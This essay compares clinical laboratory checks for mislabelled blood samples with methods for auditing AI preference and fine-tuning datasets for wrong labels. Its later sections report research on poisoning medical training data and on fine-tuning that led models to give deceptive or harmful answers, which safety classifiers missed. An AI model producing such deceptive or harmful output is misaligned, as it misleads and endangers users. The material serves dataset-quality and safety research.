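Even the best of the four misses about three swaps in ten, because many people have similar results. Combining several substances catches more. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro tested their limits on 12 reports from real mislabelled specimens. Creatinine was outside its limits in 10 and glucose in 3, but every report had at least one result outside its limits. However, the laboratory's ordinary review had already caught all 12, so the sample contains no mix-ups subtle enough to escape that review. MCV caught only 4 despite having the lowest index in the table, probably in part because its limit of 4 per cent in either direction is nearly twice what the formula would give for a healthy person.

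The evidence from children is more discouraging. In *Optimized Delta Check Rules for Detecting Misidentified Specimens in Children* (2020), Tan, Markus and colleagues took pairs of consecutive results for 57 laboratory tests, reshuffled them to imitate mix-ups, and looked for the limit on the change between results that best told the original pairs from the reshuffled ones. Accuracy at the best limit ranged from 0.50 to 0.81, depending on the test. If the two kinds of pair were equally common, as the design suggests, 0.50 is no better than chance. Absolute and percentage limits did about equally well.

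Tan and colleagues also found that accuracy correlated poorly with the index of individuality, which counts against the rule of thumb. The review *Delta Checks in the clinical laboratory* reports that substances with a low index frequently perform better, so the rule may hold more reliably in adults. Children's normal levels change as they grow, which could make a child's own earlier result harder to distinguish from another child's. The index still seems useful for ruling out poor candidates, but a low index alone isn't enough reason to trust a check.

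### What could serve as a label's earlier result

The nearest equivalent to a patient's previous result is an earlier label on the same item. Suppose annotators grade responses for helpfulness from 0 to 4. An auditor could ask them to grade a few hundred responses again, long enough afterwards that they don't remember their first answers. If the standard deviation of the differences is 0.71, a single grade has a standard deviation of $0.71/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.5. This figure combines everything that makes a person's grades vary, so the formula needs only one term:

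$$\sqrt{2} \times 1.96 \times 0.5 = 1.39$$

A response is flagged if its grade changes by more than 1.39. Grades are whole numbers, so a change from 4 to 3 passes, but a change from 4 to 2 is flagged.

If a different person gives the second grade, some of the change will come from one annotator being stricter than the other. If strictness varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 0.7, the limit rises to $\sqrt{2} \times 1.96 \times \sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.7^2}$, or 2.4, and the check flags only changes of three or four points. Few changes on a five-point scale are that large. The auditor could correct for each annotator's average first, but this would also remove real differences if some annotators had received better responses.

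Grades also have an individuality problem. In HelpSteer2, a public dataset of graded responses, 8,433 of the 20,324 training responses have the top grade for helpfulness. If a software fault swapped the grades of two randomly chosen responses, both would be top grades about 17 per cent of the time, and no comparison could reveal the swap, though it would also do no harm. Swaps between a good and a bad response do matter, and a repeat grade is most likely to catch those.

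Preference labels are harder to compare because they have only two values. A second label either matches the first or reverses it, so the auditor can't set a limit that allows small changes. Wu noted that the researchers and annotators behind HH-RLHF agreed on 63 per cent of pairs. At that level of agreement, a check that flagged every reversal would flag more than a third of the dataset. The auditor could collect five or ten labels for each pair and compare the shares favouring each response, but the repeat labels would cost far more than the original ones.

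The previous version of the dataset is much easier to compare against. Copying a file shouldn't change any labels, so the limit for unexplained changes should be zero. A script can match records by identifier and content hash, list every label that differs, and remove the changes that the transformation log accounts for. If a new release changes 300 labels and the log accounts for 280, an auditor has 20 to check. This would catch a faulty conversion or an accidental re-sort, but it would miss an error that was already in the older version. A difference also doesn't show which version is right, and in UltraFeedback the older labels were wrong.

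Most records have neither a second label nor an earlier version, but a large dataset usually contains similar prompts to compare them with. If annotators preferred a refusal for fourteen requests for help with a burglary and the helpful answer for the fifteenth, the fifteenth is worth checking. Researchers at Google have built an audit on this idea.

### Using similar records as examples

The method of Song, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, relies on the fact that a language model adapts to examples in its prompt. Show it one question with an answer, and it becomes more likely to answer the next question in the same way. If sound examples make a record's label less probable, the label may be wrong. For preference data the procedure has six steps:

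1. Remove standard phrases from each prompt and convert the prompt into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
2. For each record, find the 15 other records whose prompts have the most similar numbers. These are its neighbours.
3. Show a language model the conversation with both responses in random order, and note the probability it gives to the response that the annotator preferred.
4. Put one neighbour and its label in front as an example and note the probability again. Do this separately for all 15 neighbours.
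5. Average the 15 changes and compare the average with those of the neighbours. Flag the records that stand out most in either direction.
6. Show each flagged record, with the neighbour that lowered its label's probability most, to a stronger language model, and ask whether either label is wrong.

For a record $i$ and a neighbour $j$, the change in step 4 is

$$\Delta_{ij} = \log P(y_i \mid x_j, y_j, x_i) - \log P(y_i \mid x_i)$$

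where $x$ is the conversation with its two responses and $y$ is the label. If an example halves the probability of the label, the change is $\log 0.5$, or −0.69. Step 5 turns the average change $e_i$ into a score by subtracting the mean for the record and its neighbours and dividing by their standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{e_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

The division serves a similar purpose to the reference change value. The model's probabilities fluctuate more on some topics than on others, so a change counts as large only relative to what is usual nearby.

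Very low and very high scores have different causes. Records with very low scores have labels that look ordinary on their own, but adding an example cuts their typical probability to less than a quarter. Records with very high scores have labels that the model rated improbable from the start, at about 2.5 per cent, and the examples raise that probability but not to an ordinary level. Song and colleagues report that filters which look at each record alone miss over 99 per cent of the first kind. This result follows partly from how the group is defined, since its labels must look ordinary on their own.

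They ran the audit on HH-RLHF with Qwen3.5-9B, a fairly small model, as the scorer. Scoring all 160,800 pairs took about 2.4 hours on four data-centre graphics processors. They flagged 8,500 records, about 5 per cent, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger model from Google, judge them. Gemini found a wrong label in 41 per cent of the comparisons, which came to 3,873 flawed records. It judged the flagged record itself to be at fault in 32.4 per cent of cases, 2.2 times the rate of 14.9 per cent for records chosen at random.

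If the 14.9 per cent holds for the whole dataset, Gemini would fault about 24,000 records, of which the audit found about one in six. That sensitivity is poor for a check meant to clean a dataset, though decent for one that reviewed only a twentieth of the records.

For HelpSteer2, which has grades instead of preferences, Song and colleagues reversed the test. They used each top-rated response as the example and measured whether it made other top-rated responses less probable. This flagged 344 records. They then looked for similar prompts with similar responses graded 0 or 1, and found 70 such pairs. Gemini confirmed a contradiction in 18 of the 70, compared with 4 of 70 pairs in which the top-rated response had not been flagged. In one confirmed pair, a student had asked for articles about road-reporting systems. The response listed sources that the researchers could not verify, but it got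 a 4. Another response, to a similar request, was padded with invented statistics and got a 1. Gemini did not check at least 274 of the 344 flagged records because they had no suitable match, so the 18 confirmations provide no evidence about them.

A language model did all the confirming, and no person relabelled any of the records. The results depend on which model is used. Song and colleagues repeated part of the audit, on HH-RLHF's test data, with two more models from other companies, and all three models agreed on only 48 per cent of the pairs. Gemini on its own found 191 errors, at least two of the models agreed on 118 of the same kind, and all three agreed on 38. The instructions for judging HH-RLHF also gave harmlessness as an example of a value that outranks helpfulness, so an annotator who weighed the two differently could look mistaken without having made a slip.

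Training provides a partial check that doesn't rest on Gemini's opinion alone. When Song and colleagues trained a model on the full dataset with DPO, it favoured the labelled response in 71 per cent of a sample of clean pairs but in only 41 per cent of the confirmed errors. In most of those errors, it preferred the response that the label had rejected, even though the label was in its training data. The confirmed records therefore conflict with the rest of the dataset, but they aren't necessarily wrong, since the labels of a careful annotator with unusual but defensible views would conflict with it too.

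Correcting the errors helped only a little. Song and colleagues retrained the model after reversing 2,890 labels and deleting 974 records from comparisons in which Gemini had marked both records as faulty. Its accuracy on the original test set rose from 68.45 to 68.96 per cent. An earlier run with the same corrections, on a different build of the training software, reached only 68.55 per cent, so much of the gain could be due to differences between runs. On 142 test pairs whose labels Gemini had reversed, deleting the flagged records without having Gemini check them gave the best result, raising accuracy from 69.0 to 72.5 per cent, or five pairs. A comparison of five training runs with corrections and five without is more convincing. Every run with corrections was more accurate on those 142 pairs than every run without them, by 3.6 percentage points on average, while the difference on the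 whole corrected test set was 0.15 points.

### When neighbours are a poor substitute

Unlike a patient's two results, which come from the same body, a prompt and its neighbours are different questions, and good answers to them may differ for good reasons. In one of Song and colleagues' examples, a user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is safe to drive, and the annotator preferred a response suggesting that the user try driving first. The neighbour that exposed this label was a request for help with cheating out of a drink-driving charge, where the annotator had preferred a refusal. Gemini was surely right that the first label is bad, but the two questions share little beyond alcohol and cars, and the label would be just as bad without the neighbour.

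The laboratory equivalent would be to compare a patient's haemoglobin with that of the fifteen most similar patients. That can reveal a strange result, but the delta check works because each person has a stable level of their own, and comparing different patients loses that advantage. An auditor should expect more false alarms from neighbours than from true repeat labels, particularly on topics where a small change in the question, such as from "How do I kill a Python process?" to "How do I kill a python?", reverses the right answer.

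Some records have no earlier or similar record to compare with. In Ankara, 73 per cent of creatinine results had a predecessor from the past year. In Barcelona, the share was between 46 and 63 per cent, depending on the substance. Laboratories know which results went unchecked because the computer finds no earlier value. But a search of training data for the 15 nearest prompts always returns 15, even if none is close, so the score for a one-of-a-kind record will mostly reflect the difference in topic.

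Song and colleagues protect such records from deletion. They keep any record that is among the 15 neighbours of no more than one other record. This exempted 2,409 records, including 39 that Gemini had faulted. The rule stops an audit from removing rare subjects from a dataset, but it doesn't check their labels. It would make sense to also set a minimum similarity and report how many records fall below it and so remain unchecked.

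Comparing a record with its neighbours can also miss errors they share. If an analyser reads 20 per cent too high on both occasions, the percentage change is the same as on an accurate machine, and the delta check does not flag it. Laboratories can notice when such an error begins by counting failed delta checks over time, but they cannot detect one this way if it was present from the start. The same problem affects labels. Suppose annotators chose the flattering response in thirteen of fifteen similar conversations. Flattery would look like the rule, and the two correct labels would be the most likely to be flagged. Deleting flagged records without reviewing them would then strengthen the bias.

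Reviewing both records in a pair gives some protection. In 22 per cent of the pairs that Gemini confirmed as contradictions, only the neighbour was wrong. A mismatch between two records, like one between two blood samples, doesn't show which is wrong. An auditor with provenance records could also choose neighbours from other annotators, batches and versions of the guidelines, so that a fault in one of these is less likely to affect the whole group. Even this wouldn't reveal a preference that nearly all the annotators share, because finding it requires labels from outside the dataset.

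## Rules that catch impossible or inconsistent records

Delta checks and neighbour searches need another record to compare with, and many records have none. A plausibility rule is a fixed rule that flags a record whose values are impossible or contradict each other. It works on one record at a time, so it can check a patient's first blood test or a prompt unlike any other in the dataset. But someone has to know in advance what a faulty record looks like.

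### Limits, contradictions and spoiled samples

The simplest rules set a limit on a single value. In January 2026 a hospital laboratory in Osijek, Croatia, measured 21.52 millimoles of magnesium per litre in a sample from a woman in intensive care. The normal range ends at 1.05, and the laboratory treats anything above 2.00 as critical. Rolić, Pavlić and Sarić (2026), in *Spurious life-threatening hypermagnesemia caused by a preanalytical error*, call the result incompatible with life, yet the patient was stable and had no symptoms of magnesium poisoning. Staff measured the same tube again, phoned the ward, asked for a new sample and tested the old one for glucose. The glucose level was 55.4, about ten times the usual level. Someone had drawn the blood through a line that was delivering magnesium sulphate in a 5 per cent glucose solution. The new sample, an hour and a half later, had a magnesium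 level of 0.98.

The limit on magnesium flagged the first sample, and the combination of values showed that drip fluid had contaminated it. Magnesium and glucose were high because the drip contained them. The fluid had also diluted the sodium, which was 108 in the first sample and 139 in the second. Calcium hardly differed between the two samples, so a rule that required every other salt to fall would have missed this case.

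Other rules compare values that should fit together, and Rimac and colleagues list several. Conjugated bilirubin is part of total bilirubin, so it can't be the larger of the two. Albumin is one of the proteins in blood, so its ratio to total protein can't exceed 1. These two rules are arithmetic and hold for everyone, but others are based only on medical expectations. A ratio of the liver enzymes AST to ALT below 0.25 or above 4 is unusual, but disease can cause it, so a flag may well be a false alarm.

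Interference indices are the analyser's estimates of how red, yellow or cloudy the serum is, which reveal burst blood cells, bilirubin or fat. Burst cells leak potassium, which can raise a result from a low 3.2 to a normal 4.5. A limit on potassium wouldn't catch this error because 4.5 is normal, but the index can because it doesn't depend on the potassium result.

### The rule for glucose from a drip

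The first section mentioned a rule that found a third of the blood samples contaminated with sugary fluid. That rule came from *Detection of preanalytic laboratory testing errors using a statistically guided protocol* (Baron, Mermel and colleagues, 2012). Experts looked at six months of results with glucose above 28 millimoles per litre and decided which were contaminated. A program then searched for the cut-offs that best separated the contaminated results from the rest. According to Lorde and colleagues, contamination was likely if glucose was above 44 and the anion gap was at most 15. Baron and colleagues' summary gives 37 and 16.5, along with a low average glucose over the previous 30 days. They built more than one decision tree, which may explain the difference.

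The anion gap is sodium minus chloride and bicarbonate. When diabetes really does drive glucose to such levels, acids often build up in the blood and use up bicarbonate, so the gap widens. Fluid from a glucose drip dilutes all three substances, and the gap shrinks. Suppose a patient has a glucose of 6 and a gap of 12, and a fraction $f$ of the tube is 5 per cent glucose solution, which contains about 278 millimoles per litre. The analyser will then find

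$$\text{glucose} = 6(1-f) + 278f, \qquad \text{gap} = 12(1-f)$$

The rule detects contamination only when drip fluid makes up at least about 14 per cent of the tube. At 20 per cent, glucose is 60 and the gap is 9.6, so the rule flags the sample. At 10 per cent, glucose is only 33 and the sample passes.

The rule found 14 of the 43 contaminated samples with glucose above 28. It missed 24 because it applies only when glucose is above 44. The other five had glucose above 44, so their gap must have been too wide, perhaps because those patients also had acid in their blood. Lowering the glucose limit to 28 would make the rule apply to those 24 samples, but it would also stop correct results from people with diabetes whose gap is normal. The strict limit is probably one reason the rule raised no false alarms.

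A rule also works only if the record contains the values it checks. The ward in Osijek had ordered only salts and minerals, not glucose or bicarbonate, so this rule could not have caught that sample.

### From single rules to autoverification

Autoverification is the automatic release of results that pass every rule, so that people review only the rest. Rimac and colleagues' 2025 recommendations for Croatian laboratories begin with six standard rules:

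1. The patient's age and sex are on file.
2. The analyser gave no warning that affects the result.
3. The interference indices are within their limits.
4. The result lies in a range that the laboratory has chosen for automatic release.
5. The result is not critical, since a person must confirm critical results and report them at once.
6. The delta check raises no flag.

Laboratories can add consistency rules or block automatic release when the analyser fails quality control. All the rules have equal weight, and a result that breaks any of them goes to a person.

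False alarms therefore accumulate. If the rules' false alarms are independent and rule $i$ passes a share $s_i$ of correct results (its specificity), all the rules together pass a share $s_1 s_2 \cdots s_n$. Six rules that each pass 95 per cent of correct results would together pass only 74 per cent. Lorde and colleagues describe one laboratory whose rules passed 50 to 65 per cent of samples, while a model that weighed many values at once passed 87 to 94 per cent.

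Before relying on the system, the laboratory enters made-up results just below, at and just above each limit, as well as absurd ages and missing values. Then the computer and the staff each judge the same real results. Results that the computer would have released but a person would have stopped need the closest attention.

This comparison assumes that the staff are usually right, and they may not be. In *Artificial Neural Network Approach in Laboratory Test Reporting* (2016), Demirci and colleagues trained a neural network to accept or reject results by criteria that seven specialists had agreed on. They compared its decisions on 3,829 samples with those specialists had made during routine work. Specialists then reviewed the disagreements again, without time pressure. They concluded that 127 results that people had accepted and the network had rejected were invalid, and that 9 that people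 had rejected were valid.

The published sensitivity rose from 27.8 to 91 per cent after this review, but the paper seems to use the word in an unusual sense. The network raised at least 127 apparent false alarms in 3,829 samples, so its specificity before the review could not have been the reported 99.7 per cent. The numbers fit if "sensitivity" means the share of the network's rejections that people upheld, roughly 55 of 200 at first and 180 of 200 afterwards, which would make it a positive predictive value. The specialists re-examined only disagreements, so invalid results that both the network and people had accepted remain uncounted.

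An auditor who tests a rule against annotators' first verdicts could make the same mistake and count some of the rule's best finds as false alarms. It would be safer to have someone else carefully recheck the records where the rule and the annotator disagree.

### Five rules for preference and fine-tuning data

The table lists five proposed rules for training data, modeled on the laboratory's. An auditor would still need to measure how often these rules raise false alarms on the dataset being audited.

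| Flag the record if... | Errors this catches | Correct records it would also stop |
|---|---|---|
| the same pair appears elsewhere with the opposite label | Label flips, and conversions that reversed part of a dataset | Honest disagreements between annotators |
| the label contradicts the rationale saved with it | Scores or labels that software changed after the judgement | Choices between two poor responses, where the rationale criticises the winner |
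| the preferred response is empty or breaks off | Failed generation, lost text and responses cut at a length limit | Code, lists and other text that properly ends without a full stop |
| the preferred answer fails a calculation or a test | Wrong sums, and programs that don't work | Right answers in an unexpected format, and right answers where the reference solution is wrong |
| a response tagged as compliance is a refusal | Tags that someone assigned wrongly or software attached to the wrong response | Stories in which a character refuses, and answers that decline one part of a request but do the rest |

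A script can find identical pairs by hashing the whole conversation and both responses, ignoring the order of the responses, and then flag those with conflicting labels. As with repeat labels, honest disagreement between annotators would cause many of the flags. The rule works better for labels that a script derives from scores, because the same scores should always produce the same label. A related rule flags any label that prefers one of two identical responses. Neither response can be better, so such a label is the closest equivalent to a laboratory's impossible value.

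Comparing labels with rationales would have exposed UltraFeedback's inflated scores. If annotators write sentences such as "Response A is better", a script can do the comparison. Free-form critiques need a person or a language model to read them, which introduces new errors. The annotator also has to write the rationale before anything can swap the label, because Wu's participants readily gave reasons for choices they had not made, and such a rationale would agree with the wrong label.

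The best evidence that a response was truncated is often the generating program's record of whether the model finished or hit a length limit. Like an interference index, this record describes the condition of the text regardless of how well it reads. In a preference pair, the rule should apply only to the preferred response, because if the annotator rejected the truncated one, the label is probably right. In fine-tuning data, every response needs checking because the model imitates them all.

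Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026), in *Knowingly Wrong*, used a calculation rule in reverse to collect wrong answers to school mathematics problems. They compared the number in each answer's last sentence with the known solution and discarded the answers that matched. One of the wrong solutions correctly arrives at 120 × 0.90 but gives the result as 110 instead of 108. A limit on plausible values would not catch 110, so the only way to find the error is to redo the multiplication. In preference data, a flag is much stronger evidence of a wrong label if the preferred answer fails and the rejected one passes, because when both answers are wrong the annotator may have sensibly chosen the better explanation.

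Villegas-Suarez and colleagues also had a language model sort trivia answers into categories, including refusals. Searching for phrases such as "I can't help with that" takes less computation but is less precise. It could easily flag the disclaimer about AI in the drawing example as a refusal, even if useful advice follows.

If each of the five rules passed 99 per cent of correct records, together they could still flag about 5 per cent of them. In a dataset the size of HH-RLHF, that would be nearly 8,000 records. In a laboratory, someone reviews a result that fails a rule and often releases it. A developer with plenty of data may be tempted to delete every flagged record unread. The model would then be trained on fewer correct partial refusals and answers in unusual formats.

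### Checking labels against an outside source

A calculation rule depends on accurate reference solutions. MedCalc-Bench, a public test of whether language models can calculate medical scores from patients' notes, has about 11,000 questions covering 55 calculations. Its reference answers were produced largely with AI. One model matched notes to scores, another extracted the values from the notes, and scripts did the arithmetic.

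In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro recompute the answers without seeing the originals, using code and a tool for looking up the scoring rules. They ran it five times per question and generally kept an answer if at least four runs agreed, which gave them answers to 887 of the 1,047 test questions. In 220 cases the original label was off by more than the benchmark's tolerance, usually 5 per cent, and in 66 the score could not be computed from the notes. These 286 cases are 27.3 per cent of the test set. The true share could be higher, because the 160 questions on which the runs disagreed are probably harder than average.

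Simple limits would have caught some of these errors. In one record, the model seems to have read a haemoglobin of 17.1 grams per decilitre as albumin, which never gets that high. In another, a script counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice and produced a score of 16, when the patient's score was 12 and the scale's maximum is 15. For a patient with a lower score, the same bug would have produced a score within the scale, so a limit would flag only some of the affected records. That could still be enough, because one flag can lead an auditor to the faulty script. A third question called for a correction for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low. Catching that would take a rule written for this particular calculation.

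The new labels also came from an AI, so three physicians computed 50 of the scores on which the old and new labels disagreed most. Their answers matched the new label in 37 cases and the old one in 10. Some questions have no single right answer. For example, the factor for converting a high dose of methadone into its morphine equivalent is 12 in older American guidance and 4.7 in current guidance.

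Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of a small language model, rewarding one for matching the original labels and the other for matching the new ones. The first was 62.6 per cent accurate on the test questions and the second 71.4 per cent. But the team graded both copies against the new labels, which favours the copy trained on labels from the same process. Given the physicians' verdicts, some of the gain is probably real, but the experiment can't show how much.

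Most medical text can't be checked with a formula. For *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber, Yang and Alyakin planted false medical information in a popular training dataset. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system behind the study, reports that corrupting as little as 0.001 per cent of the data significantly raised the risk of harmful answers, and that common benchmarks did not reveal which models were poisoned. To detect harmful answers, the researchers compared the models' output with a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between concepts, such as a drug and the disease it treats. This caught 91.9 per cent of the harmful content.

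That figure is for text the trained models wrote. Applying the method to the training data seems feasible, but false alarms could be a bigger problem there, because training data includes new findings that the graph lacks and articles that repeat a myth to refute it. A rule that rejected every statement the graph couldn't confirm would remove many correct ones.

### Faults that nobody wrote a rule for

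Each of these rules targets a fault that someone already knew about. The rules miss patterns visible only across a whole dataset, such as a slight preference for flattery, because each record is plausible on its own.

Villegas-Suarez and colleagues found that fine-tuning models on false answers with no harmful content can make them give misaligned answers, such as deceptive or harmful ones, to unrelated questions. This happened more often the more strongly a model had disbelieved the false answers. When the training data was wrong answers to mathematics problems, which a calculation rule would have caught, the share of misaligned answers rose from 4 per cent after training on mildly wrong answers to over 60 per cent after training on the most wrong.

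The problem found in their second experiment is harder to guard against. They took 12 facts about current events and had a model write two sets of training data for a false version of each, first by instructing it to assert the false fact and then by describing a world in which that fact was true. They removed these instructions before training, so only questions and answers remained. For 11 of the 12 facts, training on the first set caused more misalignment, apparently because the trained model still believed the true fact while stating the false one.

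None of the screens they tried warned of this. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2 per cent of any false-fact dataset, and a language model that scored harm flagged at most 1.2 per cent. Both flagged 76 to 99 per cent of the records in datasets of openly bad medical and financial advice, so they find the kind of fault they were built for. Another screen measured eight traits, including dishonesty, from patterns in the model's internal activity. It responded to the falsehoods but gave similar readings for both sets, though one did more damage. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues add that this screen covers only traits chosen in advance, so it can't flag unforeseen failures.

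Checking facts against an outside source could have stopped these datasets, because their statements were false. It would not help when a new fact is true but contradicts what the model learned earlier. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues argue that a model can't distinguish the two situations, although they did not test events from after the model's training. If they are right, the problem is a mismatch between the record and the model, and reading the record alone can't reveal it. Similarly, a sound bag of group A blood can kill a group O patient, so a transfusion laboratory has to test the recipient too. The equivalent for a model would be to measure its beliefs before and after an update.

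## Estimating the probability that a label is wrong

A delta check or a plausibility rule either flags a blood sample or passes it. A sample that nearly breaks four rules therefore passes all four, although four near misses may be better evidence of a mix-up than one clear breach. To use that evidence, a laboratory has to combine the signals into one estimate of the probability of an error.

Bayes' rule does this, and it is simplest with odds, the probability that a record is wrong divided by the probability that it is correct. Each signal multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the signal occurs in wrong records than in correct ones:

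$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(s_1 \mid \text{wrong})}{P(s_1 \mid \text{correct})} \times \frac{P(s_2 \mid \text{wrong})}{P(s_2 \mid \text{correct})} \times \cdots$$

Suppose one sample in 3,000 is a mix-up, and four substances have each changed by an amount five times as common in mix-ups as in correct samples. The four ratios multiply to 625, which raises the probability of a mix-up from 0.03 per cent to 17 per cent, even if no single change is large enough to be flagged.

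Multiplying like this is valid only if the signals are independent of each other once we know whether there is an error. Haemoglobin and haematocrit (the share of blood volume taken up by red cells) rise and fall together, so a change in both is hardly more informative than a change in one. Most of the models below learn such correlations from data.

### Whether two results fit the same person

Strylewicz and Doctor applied this idea to glucose and HbA1c by building Bayesian networks, models that connect variables by probabilities, such as the probability of each glucose level for a given HbA1c. An HbA1c of 10 per cent goes with an average glucose of about 13 millimoles per litre. A glucose of 5 and an HbA1c of 10 per cent are each ordinary results for someone with diabetes, but they are surprising together.

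Strylewicz and Doctor's first study, which Lorde and colleagues describe, used results from a large diabetes trial that had collected the two samples separately. They put errors into half of the samples from the eighth month, moving some HbA1c results by 1 percentage point and some glucose results by 3.89 millimoles per litre. The network detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.79, while the laboratory experts reached at most 0.73.

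AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. A model that scores each record can flag those above any chosen threshold, and a lower threshold finds more errors but causes more false alarms. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of correct records flagged at every threshold. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen wrong record scores higher than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. At 0.79, the network would put the two records in the wrong order about one time in five.

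An error of a fixed size does not closely resemble a real mix-up, in which the other person's glucose might be very different or almost the same. In a second study with different data, a network did better than a commercial error-detection program and seven of 11 experts, and no worse than the other four. Still, two results contain limited information about whose blood it is.

### From two results to twenty-two

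Using more test values improves accuracy, up to a point. Sürmeli and colleagues trained models on every combination of the nine values in a standard blood count, using the differences between a patient's consecutive samples. To imitate mix-ups, they swapped results between patients on the same ward within the same 24 hours. With the best single value, the average size of red blood cells, the model classified 83 per cent of cases correctly. Accuracy rose to 89 per cent with the best two values, 90 per cent with the best three and 94 per cent with the best six. Adding the last three made almost no difference, probably in part because the analyser calculates three of the nine values from the others.

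Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *A highly accurate delta check method using deep learning*, trained a neural network on results for 22 blood-count measures from one Beijing hospital and tested it on results from a second hospital with a different make of analyser. The network was right in 93.1 per cent of cases, with an AUROC of 0.977. Delta checks on single substances were right in at most 81 per cent, even with tuned limits.

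The number of substances seems to matter more than the algorithm. In the same test, logistic regression, which mostly adds up weighted signals, was right in 91.1 per cent of cases, and an index that adds up standardised changes was right in 90.9 per cent. But Zhou and colleagues had removed outlying results and about 3 per cent of the most extreme changes. Very ill patients have extreme changes, so the task was probably easier than in a working hospital.

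People find it hard to tell from test results alone whether a sample has been mislabelled. For *Identifying mislabelled samples* (2021), Farrell simulated mix-ups in results for salts, urea and creatinine, each paired with an earlier result from the previous seven days. Laboratory staff reviewed 500 cases and got 77.8 per cent right. On the full test set, a neural network got 92.1 per cent right and a simple decision tree 86.5 per cent. The staff saw only the numbers, whereas at work they could have looked up a diagnosis or telephoned the ward.

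That kind of knowledge mattered when Rosenbaum and Baron tried their model on live results. They had simulated errors by taking results for 11 substances from patients tested twice within 36 hours and swapping some of the later results between patients. The review *Clinlabomics* reports that their best model reached an AUROC of 0.97 on this simulated data. In live use it flagged 217 samples. Rosenbaum and Baron read the health records of 23 of these patients and found that treatment or illness, such as dialysis, explained most of the changes. Dialysis shifts many substances at once, just as a swap does, so combining substances doesn't help distinguish them. They argued that the model was still useful because it would flag fewer samples than their ordinary delta checks.

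Testing a model on simulated mix-ups doesn't show whether it can find real ones. Tortosa-Carreres, Vañó-Bellver and colleagues (2025), in *Development and validation of a machine learning model*, used both kinds. They built and first tested their model with 432 cases, of which a quarter were real mix-ups and another quarter were simulated. They then tested it on two outside groups of patients, in which 5 per cent of samples were mix-ups, half of them real. The AUROC was 0.98 to 0.99, and the model found at least 90 per cent of the errors. The larger outside group had 800 samples, so the result there depends on about 20 real mix-ups. Someone also had to notice each real mix-up before it could enter the study, which probably excluded the subtlest ones.

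A children's hospital in Philadelphia tested a model on blood sample mix-ups that nobody had noticed, by running it on results from before and after the hospital introduced barcode scanning at the bedside. Brendan Graham and Stephen Master describe the test in *A multianalyte machine learning model to detect wrong blood* (2025), a Clinical Chemistry podcast interview. Before the change, the model predicted mix-ups at about the rate in the published literature. Afterwards it predicted none at first, and with more data a rate that was above zero but clearly lower than before. If the model had mostly flagged very sick children, barcode scanning should not have changed the rate.

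An auditor could also use this test. If a labelling company repaired a faulty interface in May, a good estimate of the flip rate should fall that month.

### The same calculation for a preference pair

A reward model can provide the main signal for whether a preference label is wrong. Let $\Delta$ be the score of the response labelled as preferred minus the score of the other response. If the reward model is accurate, an annotator will choose the response labelled as preferred with probability $\sigma(\Delta)$ and the other with probability $\sigma(-\Delta)$. Let $\eta$ be the prior flip rate, the share of all labels that mark the response the annotator did not choose as preferred.

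The label in the dataset can then have arisen in two ways. Either the annotator chose this response and the label is faithful, which has probability $(1-\eta)\sigma(\Delta)$, or the annotator chose the other response and the label flipped, which has probability $\eta\sigma(-\Delta)$. The probability of a flip is the second number's share of the total:

$$P(\text{flip} \mid \text{label}) = \frac{\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta)}{\eta\,\sigma(-\Delta) + (1-\eta)\,\sigma(\Delta)}$$

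Suppose 10 per cent of labels are flips and the labelled response scores 2 points lower than the other one. Then $\eta = 0.1$, $\Delta = -2$, $\sigma(2) = 0.881$ and $\sigma(-2) = 0.119$, which gives

$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.881}{0.1 \times 0.881 + 0.9 \times 0.119} = 0.45$$

The label is slightly more likely to be right than flipped, even though the reward model assigns an 88 per cent probability to the other response. Flips are rare, but annotators disagree with the model this strongly about as rarely.

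Because $\sigma(-\Delta)/\sigma(\Delta) = e^{-\Delta}$, this is the odds rule again. The prior odds are 1 to 9, and the reward gap multiplies them by $e^2$, or 7.4, which gives odds of 0.82. An auditor can add further signals in the same way. Suppose the saved rationale criticises the preferred response, and such criticism is five times as common with flipped labels as with faithful ones (an invented figure). The odds then rise to 4.1 and the probability of a flip to 80 per cent. The neighbour comparison from an earlier section would add less than it seems to, because a reward model trained on the same labels has already learned from those neighbours.

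The probability that a label is flipped depends heavily on $\eta$, the fraction of labels that are flipped. With the same gap of −2, the probability is 7 per cent if $\eta$ is one in 100 and 71 per cent if it is one in four. For flips caused by software faults, the provenance check measures $\eta$ directly in each batch by comparing logged choices with final labels.

It also matters what the reward model learned from. The calculation above assumes that its scores reflect the annotators' real choices. But as the first section showed, if 10 per cent of the training labels flip at random, the margin settles at 2.2 even for pairs on which everyone agrees. A gap of −2 is then close to the most extreme value that the model can produce, and so it is stronger evidence than the formula allows for. To correct for this, let $q = \sigma(\Delta)$ be the probability that such a model gives to the label,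 and $p$ the probability that an annotator would really choose that response. Then

$$q = (1-\eta)p + \eta(1-p), \qquad p = \frac{q-\eta}{1-2\eta}, \qquad P(\text{flip} \mid \text{label}) = \frac{\eta(1-p)}{q}$$

A gap of −2 gives $q = 0.119$. If the reward model learned from labels with the same random flips, $p$ is only 0.024 and the probability of a flip is 82 per cent, compared with 45 per cent if it learned from clean labels. Real reward models also memorise some labels and learn others incompletely, so an auditor should check either figure against pairs whose true label is known before trusting it.

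### Where the outside information comes from

Labels alone are not enough to determine how many of them have flipped. If 70 per cent of the labels on some kind of pair favour the longer response, perhaps 70 per cent of people prefer it and no label has flipped, or perhaps everyone prefers it and 30 per cent of the labels have flipped. More labels from the same source will not distinguish between these cases, so every method needs an assumption or information from elsewhere.

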